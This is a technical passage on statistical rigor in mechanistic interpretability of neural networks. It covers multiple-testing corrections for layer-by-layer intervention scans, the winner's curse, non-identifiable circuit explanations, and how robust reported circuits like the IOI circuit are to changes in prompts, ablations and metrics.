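Researchers seldom know in advance where a network represents a variable, so they usually run the same test at every layer and token position, or on every attention head, and report the site with the highest score. For example, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) computes IIA layer by layer to find where a model encodes logical reasoning. A scan like this is a search even if the researcher trains no alignment map, and a search over enough sites will produce some high scores by chance.

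### A scan of 240 empty sites

Suppose a researcher tests 12 layers at 20 token positions each, for a total of 240 sites. None of them carries the variable, so the true IIA is 50% at every site. The researcher draws 100 new, independent pairs for each site.

On average, about 12 of these 240 sites pass a test at the 5% level (240 × 0.05 = 12). The exact figure is nearer 11, because the number of agreements is a whole number and the test requires at least 59. The best site is expected to score about 64%.

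| Score on 100 pairs | p-value for one site | Chance that at least one of 240 empty sites scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.044 | nearly 100% |
| 64% | 0.003 | 55% |
| 66% | 0.0009 | 19% |
| 68% | 0.0002 | 5% |

The blog post *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* advises researchers who get a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect more data and aim for p < 0.001, since data is usually easy to collect. That is good advice for a single test, but about a fifth of scans like this one would still flag at least one site falsely at that threshold.

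More data does help in another way. With 1,000 pairs per site, the best empty site is expected to score only about 54%.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below α by using α divided by the number of tests as the threshold for each p-value. With 240 sites and α = 0.05, a site is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, which requires a score of 68%.

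The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the sites that a researcher reports, counted as zero if there are none. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K.
3. Report the k sites with the smallest p-values.

If only one site stands out, it faces the same threshold as under Bonferroni. If many do, the threshold loosens. Suppose that 20 of the 240 sites do carry the variable, each with a true IIA of 70%. A typical scan would then give these results:

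| Procedure | Score needed | Real sites found | False sites, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59% | 20 of 20 | 10 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 64% | 18 of 20 | 0.7 |
| Bonferroni | 68% | 14 of 20 | 0.04 |

Bonferroni suits a claim that a single false positive would invalidate, such as "layer 7 holds P". Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a first pass over heads or features, where the researcher wants candidates for further tests and can tolerate a few false positives. Its guarantee applies to the whole list of candidates and gives little assurance about any one of them.

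### When sites give similar results

Scores from different sites are correlated because neighboring layers often hold nearly the same information and researchers usually test every site on the same pairs. In the extreme case, none of the 240 sites affects the output, so the network gives its ordinary answer every time and all the sites get identical scores on a shared set of pairs. An uncorrected test would then pass all 240 in 4.4% of scans and none in the rest, which still averages about 11 false sites per scan. A run of adjacent layers that pass is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

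Bonferroni remains valid under any correlation, but it becomes stricter than necessary. If the 240 sites formed 24 groups of ten with identical scores within each group, a threshold of 65% would keep the family-wise error rate below 5%, but the Bonferroni threshold would still be 68%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee depends on how the tests are correlated. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) reviews the known results. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense, roughly meaning that a low p-value at one site never makes low p-values elsewhere less likely. Without that assumption, the FDR for K tests can be as high as α times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For 240 sites this factor is about 6, so a nominal 5% FDR could be as high as 30%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure restores the guarantee by dividing α by this factor.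 Positive dependence is plausible for neighboring layers, but it can't be assumed across a whole network.

### Permuting the maximum score

Brain-imaging researchers, who test thousands of neighboring points at once, often estimate the effect of correlation from the data instead. A family-wise error occurs exactly when the highest score among the null sites passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, so it is enough to know how high the maximum tends to go by chance. Applied to an IIA scan, the method would work like this:

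1. Run the swaps at every site on the same pairs and record the network's answers.
2. Shuffle the algorithm's predictions among the pairs, using the same shuffle for every site.
3. Recompute all 240 scores and record only the highest.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. A site passes if its real score is higher than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Applying the same shuffle to every site preserves the correlations between sites. In the example with 24 groups, the method would give the 65% threshold without needing the groups as input. *PERMUTOOLS*, a paper on permutation software, notes that this correction misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni.

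The shuffle should exchange predictions only between pairs whose base inputs have the same ordinary answer. Otherwise, on unbalanced data, an inert site would beat the shuffled scores simply because the algorithm usually predicts no change. If a scan covers variables with different baselines, the variable with the highest baseline would usually set the maximum score. Recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes, avoids this.

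The maximum also saves compute when each null run takes a lot of it, for example to randomize a network or retrain the alignment maps. The number of null runs limits how small a p-value can be, so reaching a corrected p = 0.05 across 240 sites would take 4,799 runs with Bonferroni but only 19 with the maximum.

### Why the best site's score is too high

Reporting only the highest-scoring site inflates the score even when the effect is real. Suppose ten sites each have a true IIA of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 100 independent pairs. The highest of the ten scores will average about 86%. The site with that score does carry the variable, but its score is high partly because of which pairs were sampled.

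Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this bias. A site with a true IIA of 65% scores about 66% on average when it passes an uncorrected test. When it passes the Bonferroni threshold of 68%, it scores about 70.5% on average, because it passes only if chance raises its score by at least three percentage points. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, call this the winner's curse and write that their multiple-testing approach avoids it. Such an approach limits how many of the selected features are false, but their measured effects would still be too large.

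A researcher can solve this problem by picking the site on one set of pairs and then measuring its IIA on pairs built from new inputs. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new score is unbiased and an ordinary confidence interval applies. The interval needs no correction for multiple tests, because the second set is used to test only one site. The scan above used 24,000 swaps, so even 1,000 more for the winner would add only about 4%.

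*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched for the carry digit by screening four layers, at two locations each, on tuning pairs and then testing each model's best intervention on 64 new pairs. Using new pairs removes the bias from selecting the best intervention, but a sample this small still leaves a lot of noise. One model succeeded on eight of the 64 new pairs, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 23%, so noise can explain why it scored higher on them than on the tuning pairs.

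### What to count

The number K should include everything that had a chance of being reported. According to *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to pooling brain-imaging studies, a correction should cover the different measurements and hypotheses as well as the locations in the brain. For a network, the count includes:

- every site
- every variable
- every candidate algorithm
- every size of subspace and every training run whose score the researcher compared
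- every hypothesis that the researcher tried and dropped

Testing two variables, three candidate algorithms and four subspace sizes at each of 240 sites makes 5,760 tests. On 100 pairs, going from 240 tests to 5,760 raises the Bonferroni threshold from 68% to 72%. Because the threshold rises so slowly, including every test in the count makes little difference, and a rough overestimate is safer than leaving tests out.

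A correction for multiple tests only needs to count the tests run on the final data. If a researcher picks the subspace size on a separate tuning set, the sizes tried there don't add to the count. Dropped hypotheses are harder to count, since people forget them or never write them down. Testing the final hypothesis on a fresh sample protects against this problem too, as long as nobody revises the hypothesis after seeing the result.

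Reporting the best of several runs is appropriate for some claims but not others. Sutter and colleagues plotted the highest IIA from ten training runs in their six-object experiment. They were testing whether a flexible map could fit the wrong algorithm at all, which a single success is enough to show. The same maximum would be a poor estimate of a typical run's IIA.

### False-discovery control for features

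Burns and colleagues applied these ideas to the inputs of a model. They replace one part of an input, such as a region of a photograph, with a plausible alternative and record how far the model's output drops. If the part is irrelevant, a rise is as likely as a drop of the same size. The number of large rises therefore estimates how many of the large drops are due to chance. The method picks the lowest cutoff t for which

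(1 + number of rises of at least t) / (number of drops of at least t) ≤ α

This controls the FDR at α if the results for different parts are independent. In a photograph of two impalas, the method selected only the one on the right. Replacing it cut the model's probability for "impala" from 0.904 to 0.307. Replacing the one on the left, which another method, LIME, had selected, cut it only to 0.898.

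*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a similar rule to features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, few of which are active at once. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M and asked which were related to the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

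For each feature, the method generates a *knockoff*, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about sentiment. A classifier then receives both the features and the knockoffs. A feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For an irrelevant feature, the score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cutoff rule applies again. With a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 features.

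"Real" in the title means statistically associated with the sentiment labels. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this does not imply causal importance, and the experiment involved no interventions on the model. The test may have missed relevant features among the 383 it did not select, so it does not establish the paper's claim that 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. The FDR target limits the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated experiments, so more than 13 of the 129 selected features could be false. The guarantee is also only approximate here, because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian model of the features and sparse features are often exactly zero. The result comes from a single random seed.

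### E-values

An *e-value* is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The money in the betting tests behind some confidence sequences is an example, since a fair game turns $1 into $1 on average. Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and reports the first k sites.

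The procedure controls the FDR under any correlation. If it reports R sites, each has an e-value e of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. Each false site it reports adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries. Since a false site's e-value averages at most 1, each false site adds at most α/K to the expected share, and the total over at most K false sites is at most α.

With 240 sites, α = 0.05 and a starting bet of $1 per site, reporting only one site requires its money to reach $4,800, and reporting ten sites together requires $480 for each. To test whether a site's IIA is above 50%, a researcher could multiply its money by 1.25 after each agreement and by 0.75 after each failure. If the true IIA is 90%, the money would typically reach $4,800 after about 50 tests, compared with 17 tests to reach the $20 required when testing only one hypothesis.

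The researcher may stop testing each site at any time, but a site that has passed can fail after more data, even if the new data concerns other sites, as Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) point out in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*. Using the highest amount of money that each site has ever had would prevent this, but it breaks the FDR guarantee. In their counterexample, the FDR rose to about 1.08 times α. They restore the guarantee by shrinking the highest amount with a formula, which reduces power. With one such formula, a lone site among 240 would need a peak of about $900,000 to pass. With Bonferroni, a site that reaches $4,800 at any time has passed for good.

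### Current practice

Nobody seems to have counted how often papers that scan sites with IIA correct for the number of tests. Asiaee describes a typical evaluation as a few thousand interventions summarized in one number, and recommends that researchers who scan many components either correct their intervals or label them as optimistic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists missing corrections as one of the field's sources of error.

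Some related work does correct for multiple comparisons. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 18 combinations of model and intervention method, and 14 remained significant. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) applied it across the layers of each model, though for comparisons between groups of queries and not for IIA.

The omission matters most for modest scores on small samples. An IIA of 99% on 1,000 balanced pairs would remain significant after a correction for millions of sites, but the best of 240 empty sites would be expected to score 64% on 100 pairs.

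## Different algorithms that pass the same test

Correcting for a search helps show that a high score is not luck, but not that other algorithms would have scored lower. When Geiger and colleagues tested the P-and-Q algorithm on hierarchical equality, they also tested an algorithm that computes only P as an intermediate step and compares c with d at the end. In one setting, both reached an IIA of 99%. These two algorithms are compatible, since the P-only version leaves out a step, but algorithms that contradict each other can also have equal scores.

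### Why more data cannot break a tie

If two algorithms predict the same output for every intervention in a test, they get the same score on every sample. Running a million interventions instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of that shared score but no evidence about which algorithm is right.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a general version of this. Their *information distance*, D\*, is the average evidence per test against whichever mechanism is hardest to rule out among those that would make the claim false. If D\* is zero, a procedure that limits false claims to 5% will also make the claim at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many tests the researcher runs. If D\* is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs on average at least

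ln(1/α) / D\*

tests, where α is the permitted rate of false claims.

For example, suppose a network follows one algorithm on 95% of swaps, and the only alternative hypothesis is that it follows a second algorithm on 95% of them. A swap on which the two algorithms predict opposite answers provides 2.65 units of evidence on average, so with α = 0.05 the minimum number of swaps is one or two. If the algorithms disagree on only 1% of randomly drawn swaps, the minimum rises to about 113, and if they never disagree, no number of swaps is enough.

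He and colleagues also built two small networks with the same input-output relationship at a fixed delay. In one network the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a chain. Input-output tests at that delay cannot distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials.

### What makes a question identifiable

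In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks. The researcher has to specify three things:

- the interventions, and how often to draw each one
- the set of allowed explanations
- the measure of error, D

The error of an explanation e is then the average

L(e) = E[ D(network's output under q, output that e predicts under q) ]

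over interventions q drawn from the chosen distribution. When the researcher scores an explanation by IIA, L(e) is 1 − IIA. The question is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

Identifiability thus depends on which interventions are tested and which explanations are allowed, as well as on the network. Adding interventions can rule out explanations that fit perfectly but cannot add any. Allowing more explanations can only increase the number that fit perfectly, and unrestricted nonlinear alignment maps let almost every algorithm fit perfectly. A confidence interval for one explanation's score does not indicate how many others fit perfectly.

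The paper distinguishes two causes of ties between explanations. *Underspecification* means that many models fit the data, as when several probes predict a property equally well. The main remedy is to allow fewer explanations. *Overdetermination* means that the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior alone, and the main remedy is to use a richer set of interventions.

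### Two pathways to one output

An appendix to the same paper illustrates overdetermination with a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

The allowed explanations are the possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0. Setting either A or B to 0 leaves the output equal to the other node, which equals X. All three nonempty circuits therefore reproduce the behavior perfectly, so the question is not identifiable.

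A preference for small circuits eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that includes everything the network uses, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the names of A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats the two nodes alike can favor one of them.

Setting A or B directly distinguishes the algorithms. Intervening on a node outside a circuit does not change the circuit's prediction, because the node stays at 0.

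| Intervention | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. Setting A to 1 is the same as swapping in its value from a source input with X = 1, so interchange interventions can distinguish circuits that ordinary ablation cannot.

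The size of the gap still depends on the intervention distribution. If X is 0 or 1 equally often and the researcher draws the five rows equally often, {A} is right 80% of the time. If the researcher intervenes on A or B in only 4% of the tests, {A} is right 99% of the time. The question is identifiable in both cases, but in the second the researcher needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing {A} fail at least once.

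A researcher can also treat A and B as a single site. An algorithm that sets its one variable, V, to X and outputs V then passes every swap of the two nodes together. If the researcher aligns V with A alone, a swap fails whenever X is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, because B keeps the output at 1. With balanced inputs, the IIA is 75%.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such ties are in networks trained on simple logical functions, such as XOR, which is True when exactly one of two inputs is True. The researchers kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

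One search started with circuits that reproduce a network's behavior and looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logical operations. For an XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. A second search started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could hold its variables. It found 159 alignments that were both perfect and minimal.

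One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose an XOR network takes inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and that one neuron's value is a+b and another's is 2−a−b. Each neuron's value is then 0, 1 or 2, and a researcher has to decide which values count as True.

| Values that count as True | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR is True when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | at least one input is 1 | at least one input is 0 | both neurons are True |
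| 2 only | both inputs are 1 | both inputs are 0 | neither neuron is True |

Both interpretations fit every ordinary input, but they make different predictions if the researcher replaces the first neuron's value in a run on (0, 1) with its value from a run on (0, 0). The first neuron then holds 0 and the second holds 1, so the interpretation in the top row predicts False and the one in the bottom row predicts True.

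The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, probably because the same neurons then had to satisfy more constraints. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for both faithfulness and small size.

Exhaustive counts of this kind are impossible for a large language model, but there is evidence of similar ties. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran the same search on different sets of prompts in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different components but interchangeable functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took the groups of neurons that a typical demonstration would report and tested every subset of them, in pretrained models from three families. Alternative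 groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

Some narrower questions do have a single answer. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads that could transfer the answer in the IOI task from one prompt to another more than 90% of the time. They tested five models that had the same architecture as GPT-2 small and differed only in their random starting weights. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed, and no single head did. In GPT-2 small itself, no pair passed, and the smallest set that did had three heads. The smallest set was therefore unique in the five models, but it shows where the model's answer is, not which algorithm produced it.

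### Whether an explanation has to be unique

*Realists* think that a network runs a particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. On this view, B affects the output of the two-pathway network, and a researcher who reports {A} has missed that fact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realism makes identifiability more important, since researchers can't claim to have found the true algorithm if their evidence fits several. Realists can therefore ask for tests that single out one explanation, such as setting A and B directly. We can design such a test for the example because we know where the redundancy is, but a backup mechanism in a large network may act only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

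*Pragmatists* accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough for their purpose. The same paper favors this view, and Méloux and colleagues discuss it as a possible response to their results. {A} predicts ordinary outputs as well as {A, B}. But someone who relied on {A} and set A to 0 to switch the output off would find that it was still 1 whenever X was 1. A pragmatist can ignore a tie only if the tied explanations make the same predictions for every intended use. If the intended use is control, the pragmatist needs much the same interventions as the realist.

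*Pluralists* hold that a system can implement several algorithms at once. Geiger and colleagues compare this to training a network with Adam. Adam is a more specific version of stochastic gradient descent, so a program can run both. "Copy X to the output" and "copy X twice and output 1 if either copy is 1" are both correct descriptions of the two-pathway network. But {A} is not a less detailed version of either, because it implies that changing B makes no difference. Differences in detail therefore explain why some algorithms score equally, but they do not reconcile algorithms that predict different results for the same intervention.

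Some apparent conflicts disappear when researchers make weaker claims. "A is sufficient when B is 0" and "B is sufficient when A is 0" are both true, and neither implies that the other node is irrelevant. He and colleagues make a similar distinction. One example is enough to show that some set of at most three heads is sufficient, even if other such sets exist, but showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set. When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

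Another approach avoids describing the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that researchers have no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and instead study how to determine whether two models share an interpretation.

An algorithm with a lower score can also be the better explanation. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, unlike the P-and-Q algorithm. But the P-and-Q algorithm may be more useful, because it is simpler and lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

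### Designing interventions that separate rivals

A researcher can distinguish two algorithms by computing what each predicts for every possible swap, then running the swaps where the predictions differ. For hierarchical equality with objects of 0 and 1, the P-and-Q and copying algorithms disagree about a swap at the first variable's site exactly when the base and source have different second objects. With random inputs, the second objects match in half of all swaps, and those swaps provide no evidence about which algorithm is right.

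The same method can test what a site holds. Suppose a researcher thinks that a site holds Q, which is True when c=d. It might instead hold P, the final answer, a copy of c or a copy of d, or it might have no effect. With (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base input, three sources distinguish all six possibilities:

| If the site holds | Output with source (0, 1, 0, 0) | Output with source (0, 0, 0, 0) | Output with source (0, 0, 1, 1) |
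|---|---|---|---|
| Q | True | True | True |
| P | True | False | False |
| The answer | False | True | True |
| A copy of c | False | False | True |
| A copy of d | True | True | False |
| Nothing relevant | False | False | False |

For example, the source (0, 1, 0, 0) has Q = True, so moving Q into the base run makes both pairs count as matching, and the output becomes True. The source's answer is False, so moving the answer instead leaves the output False. A real experiment would repeat these patterns with many objects. It would report the results separately from IIA on randomly drawn pairs, because selecting the swaps changes the intervention distribution.

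The three sources do not rule out one important rival hypothesis, that the site holds copies of both c and d and the rest of the network compares them. In that case, swapping the site has the same effect as swapping Q for every base and source. No choice of inputs can separate these two hypotheses, so the researcher has to intervene on part of the site, as Geiger and colleagues did when they looked for the identity of a single object inside the site for P.

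For complicated algorithms, a computer can search for informative interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes the aim as finding the lowest-penalty intervention on which two models give different outputs. In a neural network, a sensible penalty might be the distance between the changed activations and ordinary ones, since we may learn little about how a network normally works from its response to very unusual activations.

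Two hypotheses that predict the same result for every swap may still predict different results for an ablation. Sutter and colleagues, in their work on parasite features, studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. Taking that variable from 18+11, which has no carry, and putting it into 27+64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers used a linear map to find a site in layer 20 where such swaps often worked.

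One explanation is that the model uses this site to carry. Another is that the site is a parasite feature, meaning that the map ties a signal for the carry to an unrelated direction that shifts the answer by ten. Swaps would succeed under either explanation, but if the model depends on the site, removing it should cause errors in sums with a carry, which make up about 45% of random problems. Removing the site's two dimensions lowered overall accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.

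The researchers also found that similar maps could use the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition algorithm would do. Together, these results favor the second explanation, though the researchers caution that other parts of the model might have compensated for the missing site.

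## Replication with other prompts, ablations and metrics

A published score comes from one set of prompts, one kind of ablation and one metric, although the researchers could reasonably have chosen others. Several studies have changed these choices to test whether published findings hold. Most re-test circuits, again usually the one for indirect object identification (IOI).

### One circuit, many scores

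Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in other ways. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages, except at the positions in the sentence where the circuit uses those heads.

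| Change to the measurement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's claims about positions | Lower |
| Use only sentences with the names in the order BABA instead of ABBA | Higher |
| Compute the replacement averages from more prompts | Higher |
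| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Averaging each prompt's percentage can give a different result from comparing the averages. Suppose the model's preference for the correct name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2 on the same prompts. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% when the averages are compared. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

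The score also depends on the number of prompts used to compute the replacement averages. In a blog post about *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the researchers report that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the published 87%, and that more prompts raise the score. They suspect that averages over a few prompts push the model toward particular wrong names.

The hypothesis settles some of these choices. If it is about particular connections, for example, the test should ablate connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

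Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, using the compiled Tracr model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens. One of the model's connections carries useful information only about position. Zero ablation destroys this information, but replacing the activation with one from another input preserves it, because positions are the same in every input. The connection is therefore part of the correct circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods that used activations from other inputs, but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, so all three seemed to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly against the circuit that matched their ablation method.

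Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) considers such extremes largely harmless, because they tend to occur when the model's own effect is small. If the model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%. But division by a small number can't explain every failure. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the full output probabilities instead, and found ordinary prompts on which the IOI and docstring circuits behaved differently from the model. Both circuits also failed some of the hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues.

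### Repeating the search for a circuit

Researchers can also re-test a finding by repeating the search and checking whether it returns the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues did this for edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants. EAP uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each connection would change the output, which is much faster than ablating them one by one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a more accurate version, EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at several points between an original and a corrupted input. The researcher averages each connection's score over the prompts and keeps the connections with the highest scores.

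The experiments covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. The researchers compared pairs of circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections shared by both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

| New data for the search | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the original set | 0.56 |
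| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuit more than writing new ones did. This may be because a resampled set repeats some prompts and typically omits more than a third of the original prompts, so it contains less information.

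Changing the method had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common, although both circuits gave a different answer from the model on about 20% of inputs. On IOI, two settings produced circuits that shared only one connection. That result is less worrying because all the IOI circuits in this comparison were tiny and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs. Since none of them worked, there was little reason to expect them to overlap.

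Part of the variation exists before any search begins. When Méloux and colleagues also ablated each connection in GPT-2 small directly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds more noise.

They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, but describe this threshold as tentative. The index counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing periphery could fall below the threshold. They caution that instability does not prove that the circuit is non-identifiable, since more data or a better estimator might remove the instability.

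A better estimator helps somewhat. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even where the activation hardly changes. Wu and colleagues' CEAP weights each gradient by the change in the activation. On four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

### Variants of the same task

CEAP did not remove the differences between sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another.

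The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. One IOI variant, for example, has three people instead of two. In *entity binding*, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. The researchers ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each variant and kept the top 5% of connections. They then compared a circuit found on one variant with a circuit found on another by testing both on the same 200 prompts. They counted a failure only if the difference in performance was larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

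| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so it dominates the total. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. All the sequence pairs transferred, so changing the prompts does not always break a circuit. The noise estimate covered the choice of test prompts but not the circuit search, which Méloux and colleagues found to be unstable. Some of the failures may therefore come from the search rather than from a different mechanism.

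A high score on a broad set of prompts does not rule out that the model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

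On each task, the mixed circuit scored at least as well as the specialized one. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the specialized circuits, so the search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. The researchers propose grouping prompts by their connection scores before the search, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar scores don't guarantee a shared mechanism.

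### A pre-registered multiverse

In a *multiverse analysis*, a researcher runs every defensible combination of analysis choices and reports all the results. Psychologists developed the method because a researcher who can choose freely among many analyses can find support for almost any claim. *Pre-registration* limits this freedom by fixing the analysis and decision rules before the researcher sees the results. Mahale (2026) combined both methods in *Explanation Multiplicity* to study IOI in GPT-2 small.

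The motivation was legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A document based on a circuit would be of little use if a second competent analyst would have written a conflicting one.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation:

- seven objectives for the circuit search
- seven kinds of ablation
- four kinds of corrupted prompt, for the five kinds of ablation that use them
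- four evaluation metrics
- three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size
- two prompt variants
- five random seeds, which determined the sample of prompts

These options give 18,480 combinations, or *specifications*. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, or 52%, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

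In 73.2% of pairs, the two specifications led to different claims (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%), which exceeds the pre-registered 20% threshold for calling the evidence unstable. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28%. The interval applies only to this grid, not to a different model or a wider set of choices.

No single choice accounted for the disagreement. If all analysts used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs would still differ. Fixing any other choice would leave more than 70% differing, including 73.1% for the seed.

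Circuit size explains much more. The thresholds selected circuits of 10 to 10,000 connections, and the 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections all led to the same claim. That claim must be "early layers, distributed", since no other claim about large circuits was common enough, so these circuits make up most of its 3,107 cases. Differences in size also reduce the overlap between circuits. The median pair had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but 18% of pairs consist of a circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000, and their index can't exceed 0.001.

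Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the claim. The claims then differed in 27.1% of pairs (25.5% to 28.6%). This is a better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about location, but it averages over very different cases. Keeping the size category in the claim gives almost the same average, 27.5%, and the table shows these results for some of the sizes.

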